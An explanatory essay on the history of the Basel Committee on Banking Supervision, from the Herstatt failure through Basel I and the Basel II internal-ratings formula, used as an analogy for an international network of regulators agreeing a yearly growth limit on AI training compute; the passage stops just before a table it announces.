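# The Basel Committee as a model for international limits on AI compute growth

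## Bank capital, informal international standards and training compute

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is a standing group of central banks and bank supervisors that writes common rules for banks, especially on how much of their own money banks must have at stake. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten (G10), a group of rich industrial countries, set it up at the end of 1974. It is based in Basel at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank that serves the world's central banks. The Committee has never had legal power over any bank or country. Its rules take effect when national authorities write them into their own law, as nearly every country with internationally active banks did with the best-known rule, the 8% minimum capital ratio agreed in 1988.

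The amount of computation used to train the most advanced AI systems has grown about fivefold a year, and no government or international body is known to have limited that growth rate. Could a network of national AI regulators, with no more legal power than the Basel Committee has, agree on a single factor by which the largest permitted training run may grow each year? And could the network revise that factor, as bank supervisors have revised their capital standard, soon enough to matter?

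### What bank capital does

A bank funds its loans and securities partly with money it owes, chiefly deposits and borrowing from other banks, and partly with money that belongs to its shareholders. The shareholders' part, called equity, makes up most of what supervisors count as capital. If a bank has assets of 100 and debts of 92, its equity is the difference, 8. This is the amount of value the assets can lose before the bank owes more than it has, not cash that the bank sets aside.

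| | Assets | Owed to depositors and lenders | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 92 | 8 |
| After a loss of 5 | 95 | 92 | 3 |
| After a loss of 10 instead | 90 | 92 | −2 |

If a bank has assets of 100 and debts of 92, its shareholders' stake is 8. If borrowers default on loans worth 5, the shareholders lose more than half their stake, but the bank can still repay everyone it owes. If the loss is 10, the bank is insolvent because its remaining assets of 90 cannot cover its debts. The shareholders have nothing left, and depositors, other lenders or whoever rescues them must bear the remaining loss of 2.

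Supervisors express the size of this cushion as a capital ratio, which is the bank's loss-absorbing funds divided by its risk-weighted assets. Risk-weighted assets are the sum of the bank's assets, each multiplied by a percentage that reflects its risk. If every asset in the example has a weight of 100%, the ratio is 8%. If half of them have a weight of 50%, risk-weighted assets fall to 75 and the ratio rises to 10.7%, although the bank can still absorb only 8 in losses. An agreement on a minimum ratio therefore achieves little unless it also covers the weights.

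Shareholders can earn a higher return when a bank holds less equity. Suppose a bank with assets of 100 and equity of 8 earns 1 a year after paying interest, a return on equity of 12.5%. If its supervisor allows equity of 4, the return rises to 25% before interest on the extra 4 of debt. The bank could instead keep its equity of 8 and double its assets to 200, or charge less for loans than a foreign rival and still match the rival's return to shareholders. A lax national rule therefore gives a country's banks a competitive advantage, and supervisors in stricter countries come under pressure to relax their own rules as their banks lose business. According to the Basel Committee's own history, members wanted the 1988 agreement to remove "a source of competitive inequality" as well as to make the banking system more stable.

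A bank with less equity also fails sooner, after a loss of 4 instead of 8. If foreign banks have lent to it, they bear some of the loss, even though their own supervisors had no say in how much equity it held. Other countries can therefore share the losses from a lax rule, while the profit in good years stays with the lax country's banks.

### Herstatt and the founding of the Committee

On 26 June 1974 the West German supervisor withdrew the licence of Bankhaus Herstatt, a Cologne bank that had lost heavily in foreign exchange trading. Herstatt was only the country's 35th biggest bank, and Norman (2015), in *BoE archives reveal little known lesson from the 1974 failure of Herstatt Bank*, remarks that on size alone its failure should have been a local matter. But the supervisor acted after the close of business in Germany, while New York was still open. Several banks had already paid Deutschmarks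 to Herstatt and did not receive the matching dollars in New York. Bankers still use the term "Herstatt risk" for the danger of paying one side of a currency trade and never receiving the other. American Banker's *Bankhaus Herstatt Icon of Systemic Risk* (2011) puts the losses of banks from New York to Singapore at about $620 million.

The aftermath was arguably worse than the direct losses. New York banks began to hold back outgoing payments until the money to cover them had arrived. Charles Coombs of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York told fellow central bankers in early July that settlement between the city's banks had nearly stopped, and that it had continued until one in the morning two or three days running. On 1 July the New York Clearing House, the association through which the city's banks settled with one another, allowed its members to recall a payment until the next morning,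 so international payments were not final until then. London's clearing banks protested by telex, and the Dutch did the same a week later. Norman found complaints from individual firms in the Bank of England's archive. The merchant bank Schroders could still raise six-month deposits, but doing so now took half a day instead of five minutes. Charterhouse Japhet, another London house, could get no foreign exchange quotations in Switzerland. These firms were in difficulty because of a bank that their own supervisors had no authority over.

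BIS's *History* names the collapses of Herstatt and, in the same year, Franklin National Bank in the United States as reasons why the G10 governors acted. *バーゼル銀行監督委員会を通じた銀行監督における国際協力の発展* (Watanabe, 2009), a Japanese study of the Committee's early work, dates the decision to create the Committee to the governors' meeting of December 1974. It first met in February 1975 as the Committee on Banking Regulations and Supervisory Practices, chaired by George Blunden of the Bank of England.

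The governors' main concerns, the economist Charles Goodhart writes in his history of the Committee, were the Herstatt collapse, the turmoil in currency markets and whether international capital flows could last. They considered an early warning system for crises, but it never came about, according to The Conversation's *Banking's future depends on learning lessons from the past*, and the Committee spent its first years exchanging information. Capital ratios, for which it is now known, became its main business only in the 1980s.

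### The 1975 Concordat

The Basel Committee's first product was a short paper, *Report on the supervision of banks' foreign establishments* (September 1975), which soon became known as the Concordat. It dealt with a gap in supervision that international banking had opened. When a bank from one country does business in another, the home supervisor, where the parent bank is, and the host supervisor, where the business is, both have some claim to watch it, and each may assume that the other is doing so. The Committee agreed that the basic aim was to let no foreign establishment escape supervision, and it divided the work by the type of establishment and by what the supervisor was checking. The full text appears among the conference papers in Ente Luigi Einaudi's *International Banking* (1981).

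| Type of establishment | Liquidity: can it pay what falls due? | Solvency: is it worth more than it owes? |
|---|---|---|
| Branch (legally part of the foreign bank) | Host first, with the home supervisor also concerned | Home |
| Subsidiary (a separate local company under one foreign bank) | Host first | Mainly host |
| Joint venture (a separate local company under two or more parents) | Host first | Mainly host |

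Each entry has a practical reason. A branch is the same legal person as its parent, so its solvency is the parent's, and only the home supervisor can judge it. Liquidity depends on local markets and practice, so only a local authority can monitor it from day to day. For subsidiaries and joint ventures, the home supervisor still had to take account of what the Committee called the parents' moral commitments, because a bank may feel obliged to rescue a subsidiary even where the law does not require it.

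The members acknowledged in their paper that they could not draw up clear-cut rules for every case. They saw that an establishment could be left with no supervisor if one country classed it as a bank and the other did not. They also wanted host supervisors to pass reports to home supervisors and to let them inspect, but bank secrecy laws in host countries often made such transfers impossible. Since supervisors could not repeal these laws themselves, they could only ask the governors to use any opportunity to get such restraints removed.

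The Committee also worked out of public view. Its chairman, Peter Cooke, published the Concordat only in March 1981. When GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, later reviewed the Committee's work, it asked, among other things, whether the Committee could tell the public more.

The paper needed revision within eight years. Italy's Banco Ambrosiano failed in July 1982. The failure involved a company the bank had set up in Luxembourg, and Watanabe traces the Committee's response to it. The new version, the Basel Committee's *Principles for the supervision of banks' foreign establishments* (1983), made home and host supervisors jointly responsible for the solvency of subsidiaries. It asked home supervisors to judge a bank on its entire worldwide business, and it dealt at length with non-bank holding companies within banking groups. It also said that a host supervisor who found a foreign bank's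 home supervision inadequate should discourage the bank from operating in the host country, or forbid it where the law allowed. Each supervisor could do this alone, with powers it already had and without approval from an international body, which made it a serious prospect for a bank that wanted to do business in London or New York.

### How the Committee works now

The Basel Committee began with the G10, expanded in 2009 and 2014, and now has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions. Its *Organisation and governance* lists four American agencies and two Chinese ones, the People's Bank of China and the National Financial Regulatory Administration. Russia's central bank is still listed, although the BIS has suspended its access to meetings. Eight other bodies attend as observers.

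The Basel Committee's *Charter* sets out its rules of procedure. The Committee generally meets three times a year. Each member sends a senior official, at about the level of a head of banking supervision or a deputy governor, who should have the authority to commit the institution. Members decide by consensus, and the charter has no provision for outvoting a minority, so one member can in principle hold up a standard. The Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision, made up of the chiefs of the same institutions, oversees the Committee. The Committee seeks the Group's endorsement for major decisions, and the Group appoints the Committee's chair for three years, renewable once. The BIS provides the secretariat, whose professional staff are mostly on temporary loan from the members.

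The Committee must consult the public before it adopts a standard. Anyone may submit written comments, normally within 90 days (45 for technical amendments), and the Committee usually publishes them. Supervisors from non-member countries have their own forum, the Basel Consultative Group, where they learn of new initiatives early.

Under its charter, the Basel Committee's decisions "do not have legal force". The Committee relies on its members' commitments to bring its standards into their domestic rules within an agreed time, to undergo reviews of how they have done so, and to promote global financial stability "and not solely national interests". The standards are minimums, so a country may always set stricter rules.

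### Soft law, regulator networks and treaties

Lawyers use the term soft law for written rules of this kind, which states or agencies agree to follow but which do not legally bind them. The Basel Committee's 1983 paper is a clear early example. The Committee explained that the paper's principles were not necessarily part of any member's law, but were "recommended guidelines of best practices" that all members had undertaken to work towards "according to the means available to them". The last phrase matters because a supervisor can promise to use the powers it has but not what its parliament will do.

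The Basel Committee is a regulator network, a standing group of national regulators who agree common rules directly with one another, without a treaty. Governments negotiate and sign treaties, and in many countries the legislature must also approve them. Once in force, a treaty binds the state under international law, whoever is in office, and amending it usually means repeating much of the negotiation and approval. According to *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance*, the Committee's charter is not a treaty, the Committee is not an international organisation and has no legal personality, and agreements among its members are not formally a source of law. Even so, countries that are not members have adopted its standards.

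The network form has an advantage over a treaty: the people who agree on a rule also apply it, and they can change it without reopening a treaty. But no court can enforce members' commitments. Members have mostly kept them anyway, partly because other members review their rules and publish the results.

Soft law can also become binding law through what specialists call transposition, in which a legislature or an authority with rule-making power turns an internationally agreed standard into national or EU law. An early example appears in the same papers from 1981. In June 1979 the President of the BIS, on behalf of the governors, wrote to the supervisors of the G10 countries and Switzerland to express the hope that they would supervise each bank on the basis of its entire worldwide business. The European Commission, which drafts European law, then proposed a directive to make such supervision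 a legal obligation for every member state, and acknowledged that the governors' initiative had affected the proposal's timing. Four of those states, including Germany and Italy, had no provision for such supervision at the time.

### Training compute and its growth

Training compute is easier to define than bank capital but harder for outsiders to observe. A developer trains a model by using a very large body of data to adjust its parameters, the numbers inside it. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

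Training compute can be calculated directly in two ways. The first uses the size of the model and the amount of training data. For language models of the usual design, a common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training data. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Under this rule, that corresponds to roughly 15.6 trillion tokens. The second way uses the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. If a developer runs 100,000 chips, each with a capacity of 10¹⁵ operations a second, at 40% of capacity for 10 million seconds (about 116 days), the total is 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

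When developers disclose too little for either method, as many do, Epoch AI infers a language model's compute from its scores on standard tests. When its researchers tried this on models whose compute they knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That error is tolerable in a history of the field but too large for enforcing a legal limit, so a regulator would need the developer's own records, much as a bank supervisor needs the bank's books.

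The compute growth factor is the number by which the largest permitted training run is multiplied each year. If the limit now is C and the factor is g, the limit after n years is C × gⁿ. A factor of 2 would double the limit every year, making it 8 times as high after three years, while a factor of 5 would make it 125 times as high. Some laws already contain a compute threshold, which is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. Unlike a limit set by the growth factor, a threshold does not ban larger runs. The growth factor also differs from a capital ratio, because a bank below the minimum can comply by raising money from shareholders, whereas a developer at the compute limit could only wait for the limit to rise.

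Countries would have the same reason to share a factor that bank supervisors had to cooperate, which is that harm can cross borders. A country with a higher factor would let its developers build larger models than their rivals, and any harm from such a model could spread to other countries. This is an argument by analogy. Herstatt is evidence that bank failures cross borders, but the claim about AI needs its own evidence.

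Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (November 2026 edition) estimates that training compute for frontier language models, the largest of their time, has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% interval is 4 to 6 a year, which compounds over three years to a rise of between 64-fold and 216-fold. A longer Epoch AI series, which covers AI models of all kinds since 2010, shows growth by a factor of 4.4 a year, mostly from higher spending rather than better hardware.

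The largest training run for which Epoch AI has published an estimate is that of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. The estimate is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 24 times Epoch's figure for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The record is probably higher by now. Fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 would have given 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026. The forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* suggests 1.3 × 10²⁷ for one or two models of 2026, but this is guesswork from outside the companies. If the fivefold trend holds, the largest run grows by nearly half in the 90 days for which the Basel Committee normally consults on a draft.

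## Basel I: how supervisors agreed one capital ratio in 1988

Bank capital became the Committee's main concern because of loans to Latin America. In August 1982 Mexico told its creditors that it could not keep up its payments, and other countries in the region followed. The largest American banks had lent these countries more than the banks' entire capital. When the Reagan administration asked Congress for a larger contribution to the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which was lending to the debtors, many members suspected that the money would end up with the banks. Congress approved the contribution only together with the International Lending Supervision Act of 1983. The Act required American supervisors to set minimum capital levels for banks, and required the chairman of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury Secretary to encourage other governments to strengthen their own banks' capital.

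Congress had reason to want foreign governments involved, because American banks would lose business if they alone had to hold more capital. American supervisors had announced common minimum ratios in December 1981 but set no formal minimum for the multinational banks, according to *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour* (Jackson, Furfine and colleagues, 1999), a review of the evidence for the Committee. When the big banks did come under pressure to hold more capital, they turned to politicians. *Preference Formation, Negotiations and Implementation* (Tamura, 2005), a study of Japan's part in the agreement, describes how American bankers in the mid-1980s tried to undo a tightening that applied only to them, while Japanese competitors operated with much less capital.

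### Two countries go first

The Committee was the obvious forum, but its members discussed capital for several years without agreeing on a ratio. They disagreed about what should count as capital. Banks in France, Germany, Britain and the United States each issued their own kinds of securities that were part equity and part debt. Japanese banks held shares worth far more than their book value. One member wanted to count only equity and published reserves, and a footnote to the final text records that it still held this view. By March 1986 the Committee had produced a common paper on off-balance-sheet risks, such as those from guarantees, but had not agreed on a common minimum ratio.

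The Federal Reserve published its own proposal for risk-based capital standards in January 1986. That autumn American supervisors and the Bank of England began bilateral talks, and after three months they agreed on proposals for a common measure of capital. The Bank of England's notice of 8 January 1987, *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US*, described the agreement as a response to banks with international business, which wanted national systems to converge. *Time* reported that Paul Volcker, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, called the pact a "breakthrough", and that most American and British banks would need more capital.

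The pact bound only the United States and Britain, but New York and London were the markets that an international bank could least do without. If the American and British authorities applied their ratio to foreign banks, a bank from Tokyo or Frankfurt would have to meet a standard that its own supervisor had no part in writing. The Committee had already accepted, in its 1983 paper on foreign establishments, that a host supervisor could restrict a bank whose supervision at home was inadequate. So from January 1987 the other members could no longer count on the talks continuing indefinitely. Japan's Ministry of Finance reached an agreement with the American and British authorities during the year, and in December the Committee published proposals on behalf of all its members.

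Japan obtained an important concession. Japanese banks had owned shares in their corporate customers for decades and carried them at the original purchase price. The agreed text let supervisors count 45% of the unrealised gain as capital. If a bank bought shares for 10 and they are now worth 50, the gain is 40, of which 18 counts. If the shares then fall 40%, to 30, only 9 counts, so this part of the bank's capital halves. The 55% discount was meant to allow for such falls and for the tax due on a sale.

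During the consultation, banks and governments also changed how the proposals treated loans abroad. The December draft had offered a choice between simply separating domestic from foreign borrowers and listing countries with good credit. Banks overwhelmingly wanted the list. So did the Committee's seven members from the European Community, the forerunner of the EU, because they had promised to treat claims on one another's governments and banks alike. The Committee settled on a list of OECD members, which were mostly rich countries, and a few states that had special lending arrangements with the IMF.

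### The standard of July 1988

The Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), about thirty pages long, defines capital in two tiers. Tier 1 consists of shareholders' equity and disclosed reserves, and must make up at least half the total. Tier 2 includes most of the items members had argued over: hidden reserves, discounted gains on shares, general provisions against future losses, instruments that combine debt and equity, and long-term debt that the bank repays only after paying its other creditors. Each national authority could decide which Tier 2 items to allow.

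Each asset then receives one of five weights.

| Weight | Main assets |
|---|---|
| 0% | Cash; claims on OECD central governments |
| 10% | Only where a national authority chose it, for some public bodies or government bonds |
| 20% | Claims on OECD banks; claims of up to one year on other banks |
| 50% | Mortgages on homes that the borrower or a tenant occupies |
| 100% | Loans to companies and other private borrowers; claims of over one year on banks outside the OECD; premises |

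Banks had to hold capital equal to at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets, including at least 4% in tier 1. The first row below shows the starting mix for a bank with total assets of 100 and capital of 5, divided suitably between the tiers. Each later row shows a separate change from that start.

| Mix | Government bonds (0%) | Mortgages (50%) | Company loans (100%) | Risk-weighted assets | Capital ratio |
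|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 30 | 40 | 55 | 9.1% |
| 20 moved from bonds to company loans | 10 | 30 | 60 | 75 | 6.7% |
| 20 moved from company loans to mortgages | 30 | 50 | 20 | 45 | 11.1% |
| Loans to sound companies replaced by loans to weak ones | 30 | 30 | 40 | 55 | 9.1% |

The bank's size and capital are the same in every row, but its ratio ranges from 6.7% to 11.1%. In the second row it needs capital of 6, which is 8% of 75, and has only 5. It can raise 1 from investors, or it can exchange 12.5 of company loans for government bonds, which reduces risk-weighted assets to 62.5. Either option meets the requirement, but the second reduces lending to companies. The last row shows a different weakness, because the bank has become riskier but its ratio has not changed.

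The two tiers also make the standard less demanding than 8% sounds. At the start, the bank has assets of 100 and needs capital of 4.4. Only half of that capital, 2.2, has to be tier 1, which is shareholders' money.

The members knew that the weights were crude, and the text they agreed acknowledges "broad-brush judgements". The agreement mainly covers credit risk, the risk that a borrower fails to pay. A long-dated government bond could carry a weight of zero even though it loses value when interest rates rise. Members agreed to study this interest-rate risk further and to consider a requirement for it if they found a satisfactory way to measure it.

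They also gave banks until the end of 1990 to reach 7.25% and until the end of 1992, about four and a half years after the agreement, to reach 8%. This was reasonable for banks that had to sell shares or retain profits. A similar delay would be hard to reconcile with a limit on training compute, because at the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI estimates, the largest training run would become about 1,400 times as big in the same period.

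### Into national law

US supervisors already had the power to make such rules, so Congress did not have to vote on the standard. The four federal agencies concerned finalised the rules in 1989, according to *General Risk-Based Capital Rules*, an archived official notice.

The European Community needed legislation to apply a capital ratio. Its officials had been preparing a solvency ratio and had kept in close touch with the Committee so that the two would match. In 1989 the Community adopted one directive defining capital and another setting the ratio, and member states then had to write both into national law. According to Schmitz (2005), in *The impact of Basel I capital regulation on bank deposits and loans*, the directives applied to banks from the beginning of 1993. They covered credit institutions generally, whereas the Committee had written its rules for banks with international business.

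Japan's Ministry of Finance first applied the capital ratio in December 1988 through administrative guidance, official instructions to banks that had no basis in statute. In 1992, the Japanese parliament amended the Banking Act to give the ratio a legal basis. Tamura finds that Japan still fell short of the spirit of the standard throughout the 1990s, as its banks' bad loans mounted, and blames weak domestic institutions and officials who were not always willing to enforce it.

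Countries that had taken no part in the talks also adopted the ratio. Quillin writes that over 100 countries were using it by the late 1990s, although nobody could enforce it and nobody had campaigned systematically for countries to adopt it.

### Why they agreed

The political scientist Ethan Kapstein, whose account Tamura summarises and partly revises, begins with a dilemma shared by supervisors in different countries. They wanted banks to hold more capital to keep their banking systems stable, but they also wanted those banks to remain competitive, which higher capital would make harder. A common minimum eased this conflict, and the Committee reported that banks themselves wanted it applied as uniformly as possible. The IMF (1996) attributed the Committee's success partly to its small, unchanging membership, which let supervisors learn from and persuade one another.

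This account does not explain the timing. The dilemma was no easier in 1984 than in 1987, and persuasion among the same small group had so far failed to produce a ratio. Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, offer a less flattering explanation. In their model, politicians propose international institutions to get out of difficulties at home, and sometimes design them to take wealth from foreigners. American politicians faced voters who resented the banks and bankers who resented new costs. A rule that also raised Japanese banks' costs would ease the bankers' complaint without letting the voters down. Oatley and Nabors argue that the other countries signed because the United States used the power of its financial market to remove the option of keeping the status quo.

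Others stress markets more than governments. Capital rules became stricter in 1988, though they should have become laxer if countries compete for banking business by relaxing their rules. One explanation is that New York and London were too large to lose their business over a tighter rule. Once their banks reported higher ratios, lenders could compare them with banks elsewhere, and a poorly capitalised bank might have to pay more for its funds. That would have given its supervisor a reason to copy the rule even without a threat.

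Supervisors also had domestic reasons to agree. Tamura argues that Japan's Ministry of Finance, though under American pressure, also used the international rules to justify domestic policies for which it had struggled to win support. This tactic is common enough in Japan to have a name, *gaiatsu* (outside pressure). Tamura's account weakens the view that more powerful countries simply forced a bad bargain on Japan.

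Share price movements also don't look like the result of a successful transfer from Japan to the United States. If investors had expected the agreement to hurt Japanese banks, those banks' shares should have fallen at the news. In the fuller of two such studies in the review by Jackson and colleagues, Wagster (1996) took 57 banks from seven countries and measured how far their shares departed from their usual relation to the market around 18 announcements between January 1987 and July 1988. Only Japanese banks showed a significant effect over the whole period, a gain of 32%. Wagster interpreted this to mean that the agreement accepted the market share Japanese banks had already won and calmed a political quarrel that might have hurt them more. An earlier study, with 12 announcements and 27 banks, found losses for American, British and Canadian banks and no clear result for Japanese ones.

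Still, a government can set out to burden its competitors and fail, or have to give up the burden in negotiations. A common draft followed the US–UK pact within a year, after several years without one, which is strong evidence that the pact broke the deadlock. The draft's long list of national exceptions and its allowance for 45% of share gains look like concessions made to win consent. Shared concern made capital a subject for negotiation, but it probably would not have produced an agreed ratio by 1988 on its own. If this reading is right, a network of AI regulators would need more than frequent meetings. It would probably need one or two members that were prepared to act first and whose markets AI developers could not do without.

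### What happened to capital and lending

The Committee asked for a review of the evidence ten years after the agreement, before it began to amend the standard. A working party led by Patricia Jackson of the Bank of England reviewed more than 130 papers and collected figures for major G10 banks.

| Country averages of the capital ratio | 1988 | 1992 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9.3% | 9.6% | 11.2% |
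| Lowest country | 6.8% | 8.8% | 9.2% |
| Highest country | 11.9% | 11.5% | 13.8% |
| Standard deviation (spread), in points | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The mean capital ratio was above 8% from the start, so the countries with the lowest ratios had the most to do, and their banks improved most. Countries' ratios converged until the deadline and then diverged again. Jackson and colleagues found that capital grew in 88 of 96 observations, each covering one country's banks in one year from 1989 to 1996. Risk-weighted assets fell in only 23, so the ratios did not rise mainly because banks shrank.

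None of this proves that the agreement caused the rise, since investors were also demanding better-capitalised banks. To get closer to the cause, researchers assume that a bank closes a fixed part of the gap between its actual ratio and its target in each period:

change in ratio = α × (target ratio − previous ratio) + chance error

With α at 0.25, a bank with a ratio of 8% and a target of 10% would gain half a percentage point in the first period. Researchers ask whether banks close to the legal minimum rebuild their ratios faster than the rest. Ediz, Michael and Perraudin (1998), in *The Impact of Capital Requirements on U.K. Bank Behaviour*, followed 94 British banks quarter by quarter from the end of 1989 to the end of 1995. Banks under pressure raised their ratios by 0.44 percentage points a quarter more than the others. A study of 154 Swiss banks found a very small effect in the same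 direction. A third study, of some 1,800 American banks, found that those below the minimum raised their ratios by 1.4 points a year more than the others, but its data come from the mid-1980s, when only a national rule applied. A firm minimum does seem to make weak banks raise their ratios, but these tests cannot show whether it has to be an international one. The review concluded that no study had demonstrated the effect conclusively.

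The effect on lending was more contentious. American bank credit contracted in the early 1990s, and Blum and Hellwig (1995) cite the hypothesis that this was partly because banks were rushing to meet the 1992 deadline. But companies also want to borrow less in a recession. Berger and Udell (1994), in work that Jackson and colleagues call careful, compared the growth of several kinds of loan at American banks from 1979 to 1992. If capital rules had caused the squeeze, weakly capitalised banks should have cut lending most. But in commercial property lending the decline was larger at banks with high capital ratios, and only three of six loan categories fitted the capital explanation. Berger and Udell's equations explained no more than 6% of the variation in loan growth.

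Peek and Rosengren (1997) found a cleaner test in the American branches of Japanese banks. When share and property prices collapsed in Tokyo, the parent banks lost capital for reasons unrelated to loan demand in California, New York or Illinois. The branches still cut their lending, and construction in those three states suffered. This is the best evidence in the review that a shortage of capital can reduce credit, but it covers only one group of banks after an unusually severe shock.

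In Japan, the 1987 concession became a problem. Unrealised share gains fell from 93% of the banks' tier 2 capital in 1988 to 40% by 1992. The banks cut their international lending by 10% in 1993 and 18% in 1994. Lending to Japanese industry held up until 1998, when the economy was so weak that researchers could not tell how much of the decline came from banks' reluctance to lend and how much from companies' reluctance to borrow. There was much less research on other countries. *The impact of the 1988 Basel Accord on banks' capital ratios* (Van Roy, 2005) reported that very little was still known about how banks outside the United States had reacted.

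The review found no persuasive evidence either way on equal competition. A common ratio cannot equalise costs if capital is cheaper in one country than in another. Zimmer and McCauley (1991) estimated that from 1984 to 1990 shareholders required a real return of 12.0% from American banks and 3.2% from Japanese ones. At those rates, equity of 8 costs an American bank 0.96 a year and a Japanese bank 0.26.

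### Arbitrage under fixed weights

Banks soon learned to exploit differences between an asset's risk weight and its actual risk. This is a form of regulatory arbitrage, which means rearranging business to lower what a rule measures without lowering the risk. The simplest kind required no special contract. Every company loan had a weight of 100%, so a bank could sell its safe loans, keep the risky ones that paid more interest, and report the same ratio.

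Banks could also reduce their required capital by shortening their credit lines. A bank that promises to lend to a company on demand takes on a risk before it pays out any money. Under the 1988 text, half of such a promise counted as a loan if it ran for more than a year, and none of it if it ran for a year or less. A two-year line of 100 therefore required capital of 4, and a 364-day line required none. Banks sold 364-day lines and renewed them when they ran out, which gave the customer much the same assurance of credit. Jackson and colleagues saw a similar incentive in loans to banks outside the OECD, where shortening a loan from 13 months to 11 reduced its weight from 100% to 20%. Short-term lending was indeed more concentrated on those countries than on OECD countries with the same credit rating.

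The largest sums went through securitisation, in which a bank sells loans to a separate company that pays for them by issuing securities to investors. In the review's example, which uses the American version of the rules, a bank has loans of 200 and capital of 24, a ratio of 12%. It sells loans of 42 to the separate company, which raises 40 from investors and borrows the other 2 from the bank. The bank's loan of 2 absorbs the first losses if borrowers default. The bank expects to lose about 1% of its loans, or 0.42 on those it has sold, so it still bears all the expected losses on them.

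The rule treats the 2 as though the bank had already lost it. Capital falls to 22 and loans to 158, and the ratio rises to 13.9%. If the separate company makes the loans from the beginning, the bank has never owned them, and the rule treats the 2 as an ordinary loan. Capital is then 24 against assets of 160, a ratio of 15%, although the bank is exposed to about the same losses as before. The technique works best with good loans, because investors ask for less protection on them, so banks tend to keep the weaker ones.

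By March 1998 the ten largest American banking groups had more than $200 billion of such securities outstanding, not counting mortgages. That equalled a quarter of their loans on average, and closer to half at several of them. In Europe, new issues by banks and other firms rose from $8.5 billion in 1995 to over $41 billion in 1997. Banks also securitise for other reasons, such as cheaper funding, and Jackson and colleagues could not say how much of the total was arbitrage.

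The evidence from the 1990s does not show that the weights made the financial system less stable, although *International Banking Regulation*, a critique from the free-market Cato Institute, claims broad agreement that they did. The few studies of whether banks took more risk overall were inconclusive, mainly because nobody outside a bank could see how risky its loans were within each weight. The Committee's reviewers drew a narrower conclusion, that the reported ratio on which the standard rested was beginning to lose its meaning at some of the largest banks.

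## Basel II: how the standard was revised and handed partly to banks' own models

By the late 1990s many large banks graded their corporate borrowers on detailed internal scales and set interest rates to match, but the 1988 rule still gave them all a risk weight of 100%. The rule grouped countries just as coarsely. When South Korea joined the OECD in December 1996, the weight on long-term loans to its banks fell from 100% to 20%, and a year later the country needed a rescue from the IMF.

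The Committee could have written a longer list of fixed weights, but banks could have exploited gaps in it, as they had with the old list. The alternative was to use someone else's judgement of each loan's risk, either a rating agency's or the bank's own.

### The first use of banks' models

The Committee had already let banks use their own models to calculate capital for market risk, the risk that securities, currencies or commodities held for trading lose value. In 1993 it proposed fixed charges for this risk, but banks objected that the charges made too little allowance for positions that offset one another. In January 1996 the Committee amended the capital rule to let a bank use its own model instead if its supervisor approved. The Committee's *Basel II* (2004) later incorporated this amendment.

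The model had to estimate the ten-day loss that the bank's trading positions should exceed only 1% of the time. Required capital was normally three times the average of that estimate over the previous 60 days. Supervisors then compared the model's one-day estimates with the bank's actual results. In a year of 250 trading days, losses should exceed an accurate model's estimate on two or three days. The multiplier stayed at three if this happened on up to four days, rose if it happened on more, and reached four at ten days. A bank that understated its trading risk could therefore expect its losses to reveal this within about a year and increase the capital it needed.

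### Five years of drafts

The Committee's first proposal for a new standard, published in June 1999, relied mainly on rating agencies but raised the possibility of letting sophisticated banks use their own grades. Further drafts followed in January 2001 and April 2003, according to a paper from UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development. Between drafts the Committee ran quantitative impact studies, in which banks calculated how much capital the proposed rules would require for their actual loans. The third study found that banks using the most advanced methods would need less capital than before. Regulators also criticised the banks' poor records, according to Finextra's *Data quality key to Basel benefits*. On 26 June 2004 the G10 central bank governors and heads of supervision approved the final text for publication (BIS, *G10 central bank governors and heads of supervision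 endorse the publication*, 2004).

The minimum ratio stayed at 8% throughout. The Committee spent most of the five years deciding how to measure risk-weighted assets. A network that had to agree on a compute growth factor could probably change the factor much faster than its method of counting compute.

The new standard had three parts, which the Committee called pillars. *Basel II* (2004), a paper on the framework's history and content, lists them as minimum capital requirements, supervisory review and market discipline. The first covers credit risk, market risk and operational risk, which is the risk of losses from failed systems, mistakes and fraud. The second requires supervisors to judge whether a bank needs more than the minimum capital, for example because it lends too much to one industry. Under the third, banks publish information about their risks so that investors can react.

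Banks could use either of two approaches to credit risk. Under the standardised approach, a bank looked up the borrower's agency rating in a table of risk weights that was only slightly finer than the old one. Companies rated BBB and BB both had a weight of 100%, although the Committee's reference figures for default within three years were 1% and 7.5%, respectively. The other approach used the bank's internal ratings.

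### From a default estimate to required capital

Suppose a bank has lent 100 to a company. It places the company in one of its internal grades and estimates the probability of default, the share of borrowers in that grade that default in an average year. The second input is the loss given default, the percentage of the debt that the bank would not recover. According to the Dallas Fed (2009), banks on the "foundation" version of the method estimate only the probability of default and take the other inputs from the Committee. Banks on the "advanced" version estimate all the inputs, including how much the borrower will owe when it defaults.

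Multiplying the probability of default by the loss given default and the amount owed gives the expected loss. At 1% and 45%, this is 0.45 on a loan of 100. Banks are supposed to cover it out of interest and provisions, as an ordinary cost of lending. Capital is for losses beyond that. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) sets out the formula for them, which first converts the average default rate into the rate for a very bad year:

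bad-year default rate = N[(G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)]

PD is the bank's estimate of the probability of default. N is the standard normal distribution function, which turns a threshold into a probability, and G is its inverse. R is the correlation, a measure of how far borrowers get into trouble together, and the Committee fixes it by another formula. The figure 0.999 means that capital should be enough in all but one year in a thousand. The requirement is then:

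capital = amount owed × loss given default × (bad-year default rate − PD) × maturity adjustment

The maturity adjustment raises the requirement for longer loans. The table applies the formula to a loan with a loss given default of 45% and a maturity of two and a half years, using two different estimates of the probability of default.

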